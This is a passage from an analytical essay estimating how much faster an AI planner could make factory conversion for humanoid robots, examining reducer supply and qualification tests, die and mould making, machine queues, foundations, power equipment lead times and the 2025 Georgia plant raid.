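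Past data can also replace some of the samples. *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) covers a Bayesian version of the test, which starts from what the buyer already believes about the part's reliability. If earlier tests of a nearly identical reducer were worth 200 lifetimes without a failure, about 100 more would be enough. Vague knowledge hardly helps. A buyer who is sure that reliability is at least 98%, but thinks every value above that equally likely, has to test 293 parts instead of 299. As with prototype cars, though, the parts are tested at the same time, so testing fewer of them saves money but not time.

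A company could save days by accepting more risk and shipping robots while the life test is still running. A reducer on the test rig runs day and night and ages five times as fast as normal, so it ages 120 hours each day. One in a robot that works 120 hours a week ages about 17 hours a day. The rig would therefore show most wear faults long before customers met them. The risk grows with the number of robots the company builds in the meantime. At Tesla's planned rate, 83 days of production is about 240,000 robots, containing some 7 million reducers. In the first weeks of a ramp-up, the company might build only a few hundred robots, so shipping early would put far fewer at risk.

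General Electric had to deal with a faulty part after adapting a factory in the 1980s. Magaziner and Patinkin (1989) describe how its engineers designed a cheaper refrigerator compressor and began by modifying the machinery at a Tennessee plant that made air-conditioner compressors. Nobody had ever mass-produced anything to such tight tolerances. In *Bad GE fridge compressor design from the 80s question*, a thread on a forum for appliance collectors, one owner recalls that the compressor failed within a year and GE brought a whole new refrigerator. Another recalls getting a notice by post, and GE replaced the compressor with a different type because so many were failing. These are only a few people's memories, but they show why such a fault is expensive. The company has to pay for a second part and a visit to every customer, including those whose part still works.

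Trying to qualify two suppliers at once guards against a different risk, that the buyer's only candidate fails. If each has a 30% chance of failing, and for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail is 9%. The buyer pays for two sets of samples and trials, but running them in parallel takes no longer than running one. This only works if a second supplier exists, and some parts have few. According to the industry overview for Laifual's share offering, only two Chinese companies can deliver harmonic reducers for humanoids in volume.

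Designing the robot around parts that are already qualified would probably save the most time. Laifual delivers its standard joint modules, which combine a reducer with a motor and sensors, in about two weeks. Denain and Rivière point out that better software has let robots with simple grippers do precise work, so a planner trying to save time might leave out the complicated hand. But a reducer approved for a factory arm would need separate tests for use in a humanoid's knee, because humanoid joints have to withstand more shocks.

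A schedule for one custom reducer shows the effect of these choices most clearly. The design and sample times follow Laifual's, the approval times are similar to Gore's, and the six weeks for finding a supplier is a guess. In this example, the supplier already has the machines and everything passes the first time.

| Step | Main kinds of time | Ordinary (weeks) | Instant thinking (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
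| Search, quotation and contract | Thinking, waiting | 6 | 1 |
| Design | Thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Samples | Making, moving | 3 | 3 |
| Life test, ageing five times as fast | Testing | 12 | 12 |
| Run at rate and measurement | Making, testing | 1 | 1 |
| Documents and approval | Thinking, waiting | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 26 | 17 |

Instant thinking gives a speed-up of about 1.5. If the buyer also accepted a prediction after four weeks of the life test, the total would fall to 9 weeks, a speed-up of 2.9. Cutting it to 5 weeks, a speed-up of 5.2, would require a buyer willing to accept shipments before the test was complete. The ordinary total of 26 weeks is at the fast end of the range Laifual reports for its own products, 180 days to a year from concept to volume production.

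### The supply of reducers

A qualified supplier may still be unable to make enough parts. Denain and Rivière estimated how many humanoid robots the world could build each year if all existing output of each component went into them.

| Component | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
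| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | about 4,500,000 |

The supply of reducers sets the lowest limit on humanoid production, at about 500,000 robots a year. Each robot needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, and annual supply is about 3 million and 2 million respectively. That limit is about 30 times the number of humanoids built in 2025, but only half the planned capacity of Tesla's Fremont line. The real limit is lower, since other industries will keep buying reducers.

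The estimate also assumes a fairly simple robot. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think hands like these could triple the number of reducers per robot. If all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, the world's supply would only be enough for about 210,000 robots, and existing factories may not be equipped to make the gears small enough for fingers.

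Figures from Laifual's industry overview suggest that strain wave gears may already be scarcer than the table implies. Denain and Rivière count about 12 million a year worldwide, presumably for all uses. According to the overview, 1.4 million were sold for robots in China in 2025, and the world market is worth about two and a half times China's. That suggests at most 3 to 4 million a year for robots worldwide, enough for fewer than 200,000 humanoids at 20 gears each.

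Supply can grow, because making reducers requires precision but no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans. If demand suddenly jumped, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Both estimates assume that humans manage the expansion.

Later figures show that the expansion has begun. 绿的谐波 (2026), the largest Chinese maker of harmonic reducers, reported that its revenue rose 47% in 2025 and 43% in the first quarter of 2026. 纽氏达特, which makes planetary reducers, plans a plant for 1.5 million a year, half of Denain and Rivière's worldwide count. Laifual plans to add capacity for 800,000 harmonic reducers. The German company Schaeffler aims to produce humanoid gearboxes in 2027 but has not disclosed how many (Humanoid Guide, *Schaeffler targets 2027 for humanoid gearbox production*).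 The overview forecasts that Chinese sales of harmonic reducers for robots will grow almost 15-fold between 2025 and 2030. Laifual paid for that forecast, so it may be optimistic.

Humanoid production is well below the ceiling for now. TrendForce, a research company cited by I-Connect007, forecast shipments of just over 50,000 in 2026. *Global Humanoid Robot Harmonic Reducers Market 2026*, from MarketPublishers, argues that weak demand is the main constraint, since one advanced line could make 100,000 to 200,000 reducers a year. Yet Laifual's new plant ran at 97% of capacity in late 2025, and in its draft prospectus (2026), Zhejiang Fine Motion gives a capacity bottleneck as one reason for selling shares. Humanoid demand can be weak while these companies are short of capacity, because they also supply ordinary industrial robots.

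### Too few machines or too little proof

A robot maker that is short of gears may be waiting for more production capacity or for a supplier to be qualified. In the first case, the approved production lines are already running at full capacity. At the end of April 2026, Laifual had orders for 344,000 harmonic reducers, nearly nine months of production at its December 2025 capacity. It needs more machines, and how soon it gets them depends partly on machine builders' order backlogs.

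Qualification can delay a supplier even when its machines are ready, because customers can't yet trust the parts. Laifual began selling a compact reducer for humanoids in 2025 but doesn't expect to make it in volume until 2027. By April it had orders for about 700, so weak demand may be part of the reason. Its first harmonic reducers also took two years, from 2015 to 2017. A company that has never made harmonic reducers needs at least three to five years of development and validation, according to Gasgoo's *Laifual Drive Launches IPO, Plans to List on June 30*. If demand for robots surged, copying an approved line would therefore be much faster than starting a new supplier.

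A superintelligence could also try to get more out of existing factories by improving their processes. Laifual says that a newer way of cutting gear teeth reduced the machining time for core parts from two or three hours to under 15 minutes. A change like that can relieve a capacity shortage without a new building. But because the process has changed, a customer who had approved the old gears would have to approve the new ones, and might want to run another life test first.

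## Making the dies, machines and automation cells

A supplier needs tools before it can run its trial at full rate, and the plant needs dies, machines and automated cells of its own. Car body dies are among the largest tools and take many months to make, so they are a useful example of where the time goes.

### One large stamping die

A press makes a car's front fender by squeezing a flat sheet of steel between the two halves of a die. The first die, called the draw die, gives the panel most of its shape, and others then trim the edges, bend the flanges and punch the holes. According to *How Much Does A Metal Stamping Die Cost?*, a price guide from the toolmaker Abis Mould, each die in the line weighs 20 to 30 tons.

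Engineers first design the dies and work out how the sheet will stretch. A workshop then carves a full-size model of each die in polystyrene foam. A foundry packs the foam in sand and pours in molten iron, which burns the foam away and takes its shape. Once the casting has cooled, a milling machine cuts the flat faces and slots, then goes over the curved surface in many fine passes. Toolmakers harden the areas that will wear, fit the moving parts and polish the surface by hand. Finally, during try-out, they press a panel, measure it, correct the die and press another.

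The table gives average times for four American and two Japanese die shops, from the Center for Automotive Research's *A Collaborative Business Model for the Tool and Die Industry* (2002). Hardening usually takes days and presumably falls under machining and assembly.

| Step | American shops (weeks) | Japanese shops (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Patterns and castings | 5.8 | 5.1 |
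| Machining and assembly | 16.4 | 6.4 |
| Try-out | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| Total | 34.4 | 19.5 |

These figures are old and cover only six shops, but the trade magazine The Fabricator gives a similar figure, 30 weeks, for building a large production die. The design work before that can take months.

Design takes 13% of the American total, so instant design would make the whole job only 1.15 times as fast. The Japanese shops spent slightly longer on design than the American ones and still finished 1.8 times as fast. Their dies had fewer inserts and moving parts, and workers had kits of standard screws and hoses ready before assembly began. Their customers also helped by designing simpler panels, asking for fewer late changes and staying with the same suppliers for years. The Center for Automotive Research doubts that a Japanese shop could have made dies for an American panel at its usual price.

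Disagreements with customers can also take a lot of time. The Fabricator describes a typical case in which a customer insists on a part that the die shop can't make as drawn. By the time the customer agrees to rounder corners, 65% of the time for designing and building the die has passed, and the first acceptable part arrives six weeks late. A superintelligent designer would probably spot the problem in minutes, but the customer would still have to accept its judgment.

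Try-out is slow because sheet metal springs back a little when the press opens. Toolmakers have to cut the die slightly off the intended shape so that the panel springs back into it, and correcting one area can push another out of tolerance. *Integrating 3D Non-Contact Measurement in the Die Tryout Business Process* (Hammett, Geddes and Guzman, 2008) reports that medium to complex panels typically took five to nine rounds over 9 to 14 weeks, or a little under two weeks a round.

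Some of those rounds were probably unnecessary. Manufacturers told Hammett and colleagues that more than 90% of parts were approved only after at least one tolerance had been moved or loosened. In an alternative called functional build, manufacturers assemble the imperfect panels first and correct only the errors that spoil the finished body. This works because clamping and welding pull thin panels into line. The researchers combined this approach with 3D scans and got a panel from below the windscreen approved after one round of correction. *Integrated build* (Gerth and Baron, 2003) compares two companies' schedules and argues that a related method can also shorten the ramp-up.

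### Machine hours and waiting hours

Abis Mould estimates that each fender die needs hundreds of hours of milling. If a die needs 300 hours, a machine running day and night would finish in under two weeks. But Boos, Salmen and colleagues report in *Markets Tooling 4.0* that German toolmakers' milling machines ran for an average of only 3,547 hours in 2015, about 40% of the year. At that rate, the milling would take a little over four weeks, leaving about 12 of the American shops' 16 weeks for hardening, assembly, hand finishing and waiting.

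A trade author in MoldMaking Technology's *Lean Manufacturing in the Moldmaking Business* guesses that a mould shop does useful work on its steel less than 1% of the time. That looks too low for a large die, since 300 hours of work is 11% of 16.4 weeks. It is more plausible for small parts. An insert that needs three hours of machining and spends two weeks in the shop would be worked on 0.9% of the time.

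Busier machines have not solved the problem. German shops ran their milling machines 38% longer in 2015 than in 2004, but Boos and colleagues found that delivery times barely improved, because parts sat idle between steps. Queueing theory helps to explain this. For a single machine whose jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average wait is

wait = u/(1 − u) × average job length

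where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. At 50% a new job waits for one average job length, at 80% for four and at 95% for 19. A shop that wants to be fast therefore has to leave its machines idle some of the time. That looks wasteful, but University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Why Focusing on Lead Time, Not Just Efficiency and Cost* argues that companies organised around short lead times often find their costs fall too, partly because they hold less unfinished work.

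Some waiting comes from moving parts in batches. Gathen (2008), in *Automotive toolmaking tricknology*, recommends passing each part to the next machine as soon as it is ready. Suppose a die needs ten steel blades, and each blade spends a day on each of three machines. The job takes 30 days if workers finish all ten blades on one machine before moving any to the next, but only 12 if they move each blade as soon as it is finished, even though each machine still does ten days of work.

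A better planner should help here, because current planning is often poor. Toolmakers deliver only one order in four as agreed, according to an Aachen study cited in Tebis' *Why manufacturing projects aren't often completed on time*. Design is the step that most often runs late. *Erfolgreich Planen im Werkzeugbau* (Boos, Pitsch and colleagues, 2015) reports that designers finish 57% of jobs on time, compared with 78% in machining, and the later steps then have to catch up. Every tool is new, so there is little past experience to plan from, and urgent repairs keep interrupting the schedule. Schuh, Boos and colleagues (2015) surveyed 72 German tool shops for *Fast Forward Tooling* and found that a quarter made only rough plans. Shops often assume unlimited capacity in such plans.

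The tool shop at ZF, a German car-parts maker, used an algorithm to sort different parts onto pallets so that every pallet takes the same time at each machine and all the pallets move on together. Schuh and colleagues report that the system can keep machines busy up to 85% of the time and makes delivery times more predictable. ZF needed about two years to introduce it. An AI could design such a system much faster and revise it whenever a machine broke down, but workers would still have to rearrange the shop.

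### The queue for toolmakers

A new customer also has to wait for everybody else's orders. The length of that wait follows from a law that John Little, an operations researcher, proved in 1961:

lead time = backlog/output

A shop that has 60 jobs waiting and finishes 10 a month will quote a delivery time of six months. A customer who pays to go first gets the die as soon as the shop can make it, and each of the other jobs slips by about three days. A superintelligent buyer could also search the world for the shop with the shortest queue.

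These methods fail when every plant has urgent orders. Suppose orders rise from 10 to 30 a month for six months while output stays at 10. The backlog grows by 20 jobs a month to 180, and the wait grows to 18 months. Doing the quickest jobs first would lower the average wait, but the last customer would still wait 18 months. American factories had this problem with machine tools early in the Second World War.

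Many toolmakers currently have too little work. In Tebis' *Marktlage und Entwicklungen im Werkzeug-, Modell- und Formenbau sowie in der Kunststoffverarbeitung* (2026), a survey of 110 managing directors in the German industry, 69% described the level of orders as critical or very critical. A surge in orders would therefore start with a short queue. But nearly half of the companies had cut staff in the previous 15 months, and the industry was shrinking for the fourth year in a row. The number of toolmakers in Michigan fell from 57,000 to about 39,000 in the early 2000s, according to figures that Gathen quotes. The people who polish dies by hand need years of practice, so an industry that has let them go can't expand quickly when orders return.

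Shorter waiting times are not a priority for most of these companies either. Only 9% of the managers in the Tebis survey listed them among their aims for 2026, while 47% listed less rework.

### Moulds, machine tools and robot cells

An injection mould is a block of steel or aluminium with a cavity in the shape of a plastic part. ZetarMold, a Chinese mould maker, says it can have a simple aluminium mould ready for its first samples in 7 to 10 working days, and a steel one in 15 to 20. Sliding parts add 5 to 10 days, and each extra cavity adds 5 to 7. A steel mould with sliding parts that makes four robot finger covers at once would therefore take 35 to 51 working days, or 7 to 10 weeks.

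ZetarMold also says that aluminium cuts three to five times as fast as hardened steel and needs no heat treatment, but that using it at most halves the building time. Aluminium could save that much only if milling and hardening take at least half of the time for a steel mould. If these figures are right, the company has already removed much of the waiting, and a better planner could save less time there than at a typical die shop.

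Other companies have more to gain. NIST, an American government standards agency, describes a moulding company, Wepco Plastics, whose average order took eight weeks, including four to make the mould. Wepco wanted to halve the total. Even making the mould instantly would only just have achieved that, so the company also needed to save time on scheduling and the rest of the order.

The wait for a machine tool depends mainly on whether the model is standard. In 2015, Schuh and colleagues reported that the American company Haas delivered most of its machine tools, which started at under $50,000, within a few weeks. By contrast, engine plants have often used transfer lines, rows of linked stations that each drill or bore the same kind of engine block. Taylor (1979), in *Automotive Manufacturing Assessment System*, put the price of a line for a new V-8 block at about $20 million and found that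 a major engine change needed three to five years' notice, which covered much more than building the machines. A plant can avoid some of the delay by using many standard milling machines, which need only new programs, cutters and fixtures when the product changes.

Like a die, a machine tool needs castings, precise machining, assembly and testing, and parts can wait in a queue before each step. Its frame is often a casting that another machine tool must finish. So if every factory orders machine tools at once, their builders may need more of them before they can increase output.

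The builder of a robot cell orders robot arms, controllers and safety equipment, and makes the special grippers and fixtures. Workers then assemble the cell in the builder's workshop, test it, take it apart and ship it. In the schedule below, which uses invented numbers, the builder buys some parts while making the others.

| Step | Ordinary (weeks) | Instant design, arms in stock (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
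| Design | 4 | 0 |
| Buying the arms and controllers | 10 | 0 |
| Making the grippers and fixtures | 6 | 6 |
| Assembly | 3 | 3 |
| Programming and testing | 3 | 3 |
| Shipping | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 14 |

Most of the ten weeks of buying is spent waiting in a queue, since a standard arm takes far less than ten weeks to assemble. Removing this queue and all of the design time would give a 1.6-fold speed-up. The grippers and fixtures would then be the bottleneck, so simplifying them would save more time than faster programming.

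The supply of robot arms looks manageable. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 570,000 a year. If a hundred plants each bought 1,000 new arms, they would need 18% of a year's output. Other buyers would wait longer, but this is a much smaller problem than the shortage of reducers for humanoids.

### Which limits are physical

Even if a die never waited in a queue, its casting would need time to cool. Foundries estimate how long a casting takes to solidify with Chvorinov's rule:

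time = B × (V/A)²

The time a casting takes to solidify depends on the metal and the mould, and is proportional to the square of the ratio of its volume to its surface area. A slab that is twice as thick therefore takes four times as long. After it solidifies, a casting of many tons may have to stay in the sand for days, because uneven cooling can warp or crack it. Physics limits how fast a given shape can cool, but designers can choose a different shape, so they make large dies hollow underneath, with ribs for strength.

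Milling depends more on present equipment. The time for the final passes over a surface is

time = area/(spacing between passes × cutting speed)

A cutter that travels 5 metres a minute, in passes 0.5 mm apart, takes 20 hours to cover 3 square metres. Halving the spacing doubles the time but makes the ridges between passes a quarter as high, which leaves less to polish by hand. A faster machine would save time, up to the speed at which the cutter overheated or wore out. Having less metal to remove also saves time. According to the trade magazine AD&P, Honda's tool shop cuts the machining time to a fraction by using blocks cast close to the final shape of the panel.

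Heat treatment takes hours because the whole piece of steel has to reach the right temperature, and toolmakers usually reheat it afterwards to make it less brittle. No planner can change how fast heat travels through steel, but toolmakers can often avoid the furnace by hardening only the surface with a flame or laser. Heating can also distort the steel, so where the shape has to be exact, shops can harden it first and then cut it with sparks from a thin moving wire. The Fabricator describes this process as accurate to 0.0001 inch.

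Shipping is slow mainly because companies choose sea freight to save money. Shanghai is about 10,500 km by sea from Los Angeles, so a ship travelling at 16 knots takes 15 days, plus the time in port. A cargo plane can carry a 25-ton die there in less than a day, at a much higher price that may be worth paying for one urgent die. But there might not be enough cargo planes for a hundred plants to ship whole production lines.

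### Doing without special tools

A good planner might avoid many of these floors by choosing a product that doesn't need the slow tools. That seems realistic for humanoid robots, which have no panel as large as a car's fender. A plant could mill their brackets from aluminium and mould their covers in plastic. At the extreme, engineers would list the machines already in the plant and design a robot that those machines could make.

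Drones show that this can work. Denain and Rivière note that production of small military drones for the war in Ukraine grew to more than 2 million a year, starting in workshops with no traditional factory equipment. But these drones are much simpler than humanoids and have no precision gearboxes. Even for a humanoid with simple grippers, suppliers would need special machines to cut the gears for its joints.

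Reusing the plant's old presses and robot arms is the simplest way to save time, but they may be the wrong size or in the wrong place. At Fremont, Tesla removed robot arms and conveyors along with the old car line, which suggests it saw little benefit in designing the new line around them.

A company can also start with temporary tools. Abis Mould puts a full set of production dies for a fender at $500,000 to $1 million, and they last for millions of parts. Dies in softer metal cost $80,000 to $150,000 but wear out after 5,000 to 15,000 parts. If the production dies make a million parts, they cost $0.50 to $1 per part, while the soft ones cost about $5 to $30. According to The Fabricator, prototype dies take much less time to make, and toolmakers can melt down the metal and reuse it.

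At Tesla's planned rate of 20,000 robots a week, a soft die would wear out in two to five days. At 500 a week, which is closer to the rate at the start of a ramp-up, it would last 10 to 30 weeks, and by then the production die might be ready. Soft dies could therefore let production start months earlier, but it wouldn't reach the planned rate any sooner. The customer would also have to approve the parts again when the supplier changed dies.

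Other methods need no die. In incremental forming, a robot arm presses a blunt tool against a clamped metal sheet and traces the shape layer by layer. 3D printers build parts directly from a design file. Both methods can start as soon as the design is ready, but each part takes much longer to make than with a die. The next table shows how many machines a plant would need if each ran 120 hours a week. The times per part are illustrative round numbers.

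| Method | Time per part | Machines for 500 parts a week | Machines for 20,000 parts a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press with dies | 6 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| Milling from a block | 20 minutes | 2 | 56 |
| Incremental forming | 1 hour | 5 | 167 |
| 3D printing | 5 hours | 21 | 834 |

For small runs, the slower methods deliver parts sooner because they avoid months of toolmaking. At 20,000 parts a week, a plant would need dozens or hundreds of machines for each type of part, and would have to wait for somebody to build them.

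Printing seems more useful for the tools that hold and move parts, since a plant needs only a few of each. Stratasys, which sells 3D printers, claims that printing can cut the time to make a tool from weeks to days, and shows a printed tool that Toyota designed for testing transmissions. The claim is believable for lightweight fixtures and grippers, but it doesn't apply to a fender die, which has to withstand hundreds of tons of force millions of times.

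Some fixtures may not be necessary. Two robot arms can hold the parts while cameras measure their positions and a third arm joins the parts together. Switching to a new product then mostly requires new software. But measuring takes time, and the first two arms have to hold still while the third works. A line that allows 22 seconds per station might need several of these cells for one step, so a plant could use them early on and add ordinary fixtures for the busiest steps later.

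### One plant and a hundred plants

Planning could save a lot of time for a single plant in a hurry. The last column of the next table is a rough estimate for a fender die if design is instant and the order goes first in every queue. It assumes about two weeks of milling day and night, another two weeks for hardening, assembly and hand finishing, and only one round of correction.

| Step | American average (weeks) | Much better planning (weeks) |
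|---|---|---|
| Design | 4.6 | 0 |
| Patterns and castings | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Machining, hardening and assembly | 16.4 | 4 |
| Try-out | 7.6 | 2 |
| Total | 34.4 | 8.5 |

This is a speed-up of 4 over the American average and 2.3 over the Japanese one. Gathen thought ordinary shops might cut lead times by up to 75% within three to five years, which would be nearly the same speed-up. His estimate also relies on removing waste and delay, so the agreement is weak support. For small moulds from a fast shop, the speed-up would probably be less than 2.

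When a hundred plants order tools at once, the shops can't serve them all first, so planning helps only if it gets more tools out of the same shops or reduces the number each plant needs. The table shows both effects for the shop that starts with 60 jobs, after six months of heavy orders.

| Situation | Orders a month | Output a month | Backlog after six months | Wait (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
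| Surge, no change | 30 | 10 | 180 | 18 |
| Output up by half | 30 | 15 | 150 | 10 |
| Output doubled | 30 | 20 | 120 | 6 |
| Half as many tools needed | 15 | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| Half as many tools, output up by half | 15 | 15 | 60 | 4 |

The Center for Automotive Research describes one North American shop that raised output by half between the early 1990s and 2002 without more machines or staff, and another that doubled the number of dies it made with the same hours of labour. The first shop took about a decade, and at that pace a surge might be over before most shops had caught up. A superintelligence could tell every shop what to change on the first day, and might get the same result in months. To raise output further, shops would need more milling machines, more try-out presses, and more people or robots for hand finishing.

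In this example, better-run shops would cut the wait from 18 months to 10, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Getting to 4 months would also require products that need only half as many special tools. That reduction is plausible for a simple robot designed around standard machines, but much harder for one with a new kind of hand and thousands of new parts.

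## Installing the equipment and training the workforce

Once suppliers have built the machines and tooling, workers have to fit them into a building whose floor, wiring and pipes suit a different product. Most of the installation time goes to making and moving things, so faster thinking would hardly shorten it. A good planner could still save time by deciding who works where and when. Experienced installers often also teach the plant's staff to run the line, so a shortage of installers delays both installation and training.

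### From the old line to an approved new one

Crews first strip out the old line. Electricians cut the power, fitters drain oil and coolant, and other workers unbolt the machines and break up concrete that the new layout can't use. Tesla's crews did this in 46 days at Fremont. If crews first clear the areas that need new foundations, concrete work can start there while demolition continues elsewhere.

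Workers can bolt a light assembly station to the existing floor, but a heavy press or a precise milling machine may need its own foundation, because a floor that sinks or shakes spoils the parts. Fresh concrete has to harden before it can carry the load. A standard formula from the American Concrete Institute estimates its strength after t days, as a share of its strength after 28 days:

share = t/(a + bt)

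For ordinary cement a is 4 and b is 0.85. For fast-hardening cement they are 2.3 and 0.92.

| Days after pouring | Ordinary cement | Fast-hardening cement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 31% |
| 3 | 46% | 59% |
| 7 | 70% | 80% |
| 14 | 88% | 92% |
| 28 | 100% | 100% |

If a concrete foundation must reach 70% of its 28-day strength before it can support a machine, the wait is 7 days with ordinary cement and 4.5 days with fast-hardening cement. If engineers ordered a mix that ends up 50% stronger, it would reach that same strength in about three days with ordinary cement or two with fast-hardening cement. Special cements for repairing runways can carry traffic within hours. The minimum wait therefore depends on the material, and a planner could often avoid it by choosing machines that need no foundation.

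Electricians and pipefitters then bring power, compressed air and data cables to each station. Riggers, who specialise in moving heavy machines, usually start with those that go farthest from the door, so that the others don't block the way. Technicians level each machine, measure its position with a laser and fix it to the floor. A robot arm 5 mm out of place may miss its parts, so the technicians have to move it or correct its program.

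Before people can work beside the line, engineers install fences and add light curtains that stop a robot when someone reaches through. They test the emergency stops and measure how far each robot arm travels before it halts. Electrical and fire inspectors may also have to visit, and they may need to return if they find a fault.

A change of product can also require new permits. Hyundai planned to start making hybrids in 2026 at its electric-car plant in Georgia. It applied in 2024 for environmental permits to store petrol there, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Opening of Georgia EV battery plant to be delayed after ICE raid* (2025). US regulators can take up to a year to decide on a complete application for a major new source of air pollution. A planner could apply early, or choose a process that needs no such permit. For example, a factory making robots with moulded plastic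 covers might not need a paint shop.

### Waiting for power equipment

A new line may need transformers, which change the supply voltage, and switchgear, the cabinets of switches and circuit breakers that distribute power and cut it off after a fault. Data centres, power companies and other factories want the same equipment. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives average American delivery times for the first half of 2025.

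| Equipment | First quarter (weeks) | Second quarter (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Power transformers | 138 | 128 |
| Three-phase pad-mounted transformers | 30 | 46 |
| Switchgear | 47 | 44 |
| Wire and cable | 12 | 14 |

The wait for a power transformer, the large kind used in substations, was about 29 months. That is three to five times the 6 to 10 months that Denain and Rivière allow for retooling an American assembly plant. Even switchgear took about ten months.

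Reported lead times for 2026 vary with the equipment and the market. Power Peak Digest reports 24 to 32 weeks for standard medium-voltage switchgear. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* finds that most power transformers still take more than 12 months and the largest more than 24. PwC analysts cited by pv magazine (2026) report waits of up to four years for high-capacity units.

A converted car plant may avoid these queues, because it already has a large power supply. Welding car bodies and drying paint take a lot of energy, and a robot assembly line may need neither. But the plant might need more power for furnaces if it also hardened its own gears, and it would still have to rearrange the supply inside the building.

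A single plant that needs more equipment could get it sooner by ordering standard sizes before finishing the layout, buying used units from a closed factory, or starting on temporary generators. These methods would help much less if a hundred plants were converting at once. Power Magazine cites an estimated American shortfall in 2025 of 30% for power transformers and 10% for smaller distribution transformers. Manufacturers told Wood Mackenzie that shortages of raw materials and technical workers were holding back expansion. However, Rystad Energy expects nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of new transformer manufacturing capacity in 2026, so the wait may shorten before any wave of conversions begins.

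### Cranes, crews and working hours

Inside the plant, the overhead crane is often the bottleneck. Suppose 120 machines each need three hours of a single crane's time. The lifts take 45 days if the crane runs eight hours a day, and 18 days if it runs 20. A second crane on the same rails would help less than one might expect, because the two can't pass each other.

Adding crews also works only up to a point. People block aisles, wait for one another to finish overhead and have to move one another's materials. Suppose each extra crew in an area slows every crew there by 5%. The work that n crews do in a day, measured in days of one undisturbed crew, is then

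work = n × (1 − 0.05 × (n − 1))

The next table compares this with a better plan, in which each extra crew slows the others by only 2%. The percentages are invented.

| Crews | Work a day, 5% interference | Work a day, 2% interference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 10.8 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 12.4 |

Fifteen crews get less done than 10 without the better plan, but with it the plant can use 20 crews and more than double its best daily output. A superintelligence that tracked every person, pallet and lift could probably reduce interference between crews greatly, but the company would need twice as many crews to benefit fully. Crowding and haste are also dangerous. Two workers died in forklift accidents in 2025 during construction of the Georgia battery plant next to Hyundai's car factory.

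Doing more of the work elsewhere also reduces crowding. Electricians can mount pipes and cables on frames in a workshop while others are still demolishing the old line. In 2015 the Chinese company Broad put up a 57-storey tower in Changsha in 19 working days, but it had already spent about four and a half months making the modules. In a factory, too, prefabrication mainly shortens the downtime.

Round-the-clock work has a better record of shortening whole projects. In 1994 an earthquake brought down bridges on the Santa Monica Freeway in Los Angeles, and the contractor C. C. Myers rebuilt them in 66 days under a contract that allowed 140. Crews worked day and night, and the state paid a bonus of $200,000 for each day saved. The job went 2.1 times as fast as the contract required, though a contractor working at an ordinary pace might also have finished early.

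American nuclear plants have achieved a similar gain. Operators cut the average refuelling shutdown from more than 100 days in 1990 to about 40 in the early 2000s, a speed-up of roughly 2.5 times. They prepared more of the work in advance, but they also moved some maintenance out of the shutdown and did it while the reactor was running, so the same work did not necessarily go 2.5 times as fast. They also had a decade of shutdowns to learn from, whereas a car plant might change to robots only once.

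A hypothetical schedule shows how a factory could save a similar share of the time. The assumption is that working three shifts cuts each step to 40% of its usual length, rather than a third, because handovers and crowding slow the work. Extra shifts don't make concrete harden faster, so the planner also chooses a stronger, faster-hardening mix.

| Step | One shift (days) | Three shifts (days) |
|---|---|---|
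| Stripping the old line | 30 | 12 |
| Digging and pouring foundations | 15 | 6 |
| Hardening | 7 | 2 |
| Power, air and data | 25 | 10 |
| Moving in and aligning machines | 40 | 16 |
| Safety tests and approval | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 127 | 50 |

The speed-up is 2.5. But if the plant needs new switchgear, orders it on the first day and has to wait 44 weeks (308 days) for it before starting the safety tests, the total becomes 318 days with one shift and 312 with three. The extra shifts then save six days, far less than ordering the switchgear ten months earlier would.

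### The raid on the Georgia battery plant

Three shifts also need about three times as many installers, and very few people can install some machines. A federal immigration raid in the United States showed how much a plant can depend on such specialists. It took place on 4 September 2025 at the battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building in Ellabell, Georgia. Kang (2026), in *Georgia Hyundai ICE Raid*, counts 317 South Koreans among the 475 people arrested. Most of the South Koreans were technicians whom LG and its subcontractors had sent to install equipment and train American workers. According to a Hyundai official cited in Nam (2026), *LG, Hyundai distance themselves from workers' legal actions over Georgia raid*, none of them were Hyundai's own employees.

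The Georgia plant looked almost finished, and work inside had reached test runs. Machine installation stopped after an ICE raid, partly because much of the equipment was proprietary and unfamiliar to local contractors. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Hyundai CEO says ICE raid on Georgia plant set back* (2025) quotes Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, who said the delay depended on getting foreign workers back "because the knowledge is not here". The owners were spending $4.3 billion on the plant, so lack of money did not cause the delay.

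LG had resumed construction by mid-October, according to Lokmat Times' *LG Energy Solution resumes U.S. plant construction after detention ordeal* (2025). Machine installation restarted later, about two months after the raid. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Some Korean techs swept up in Hyundai campus ICE raid return* (2025) cites an estimate that about 30 of the detained workers were back by then, less than a tenth of the South Koreans arrested. Other technicians may have helped, but the restart suggests that a few dozen experts can determine whether installation proceeds.

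It is harder to say how much later the plant opened.

| Date | Reported schedule |
|---|---|
| Before the raid | Opening in early 2026 |
| September 2025 | Muñoz expects a delay of at least two to three months |
| November 2025 | Hyundai expects operation in the first half of 2026 |
| April 2026 | Muñoz describes the plant as "launching on time" |
| September 2026 | Preparations continue for mass production within the year |

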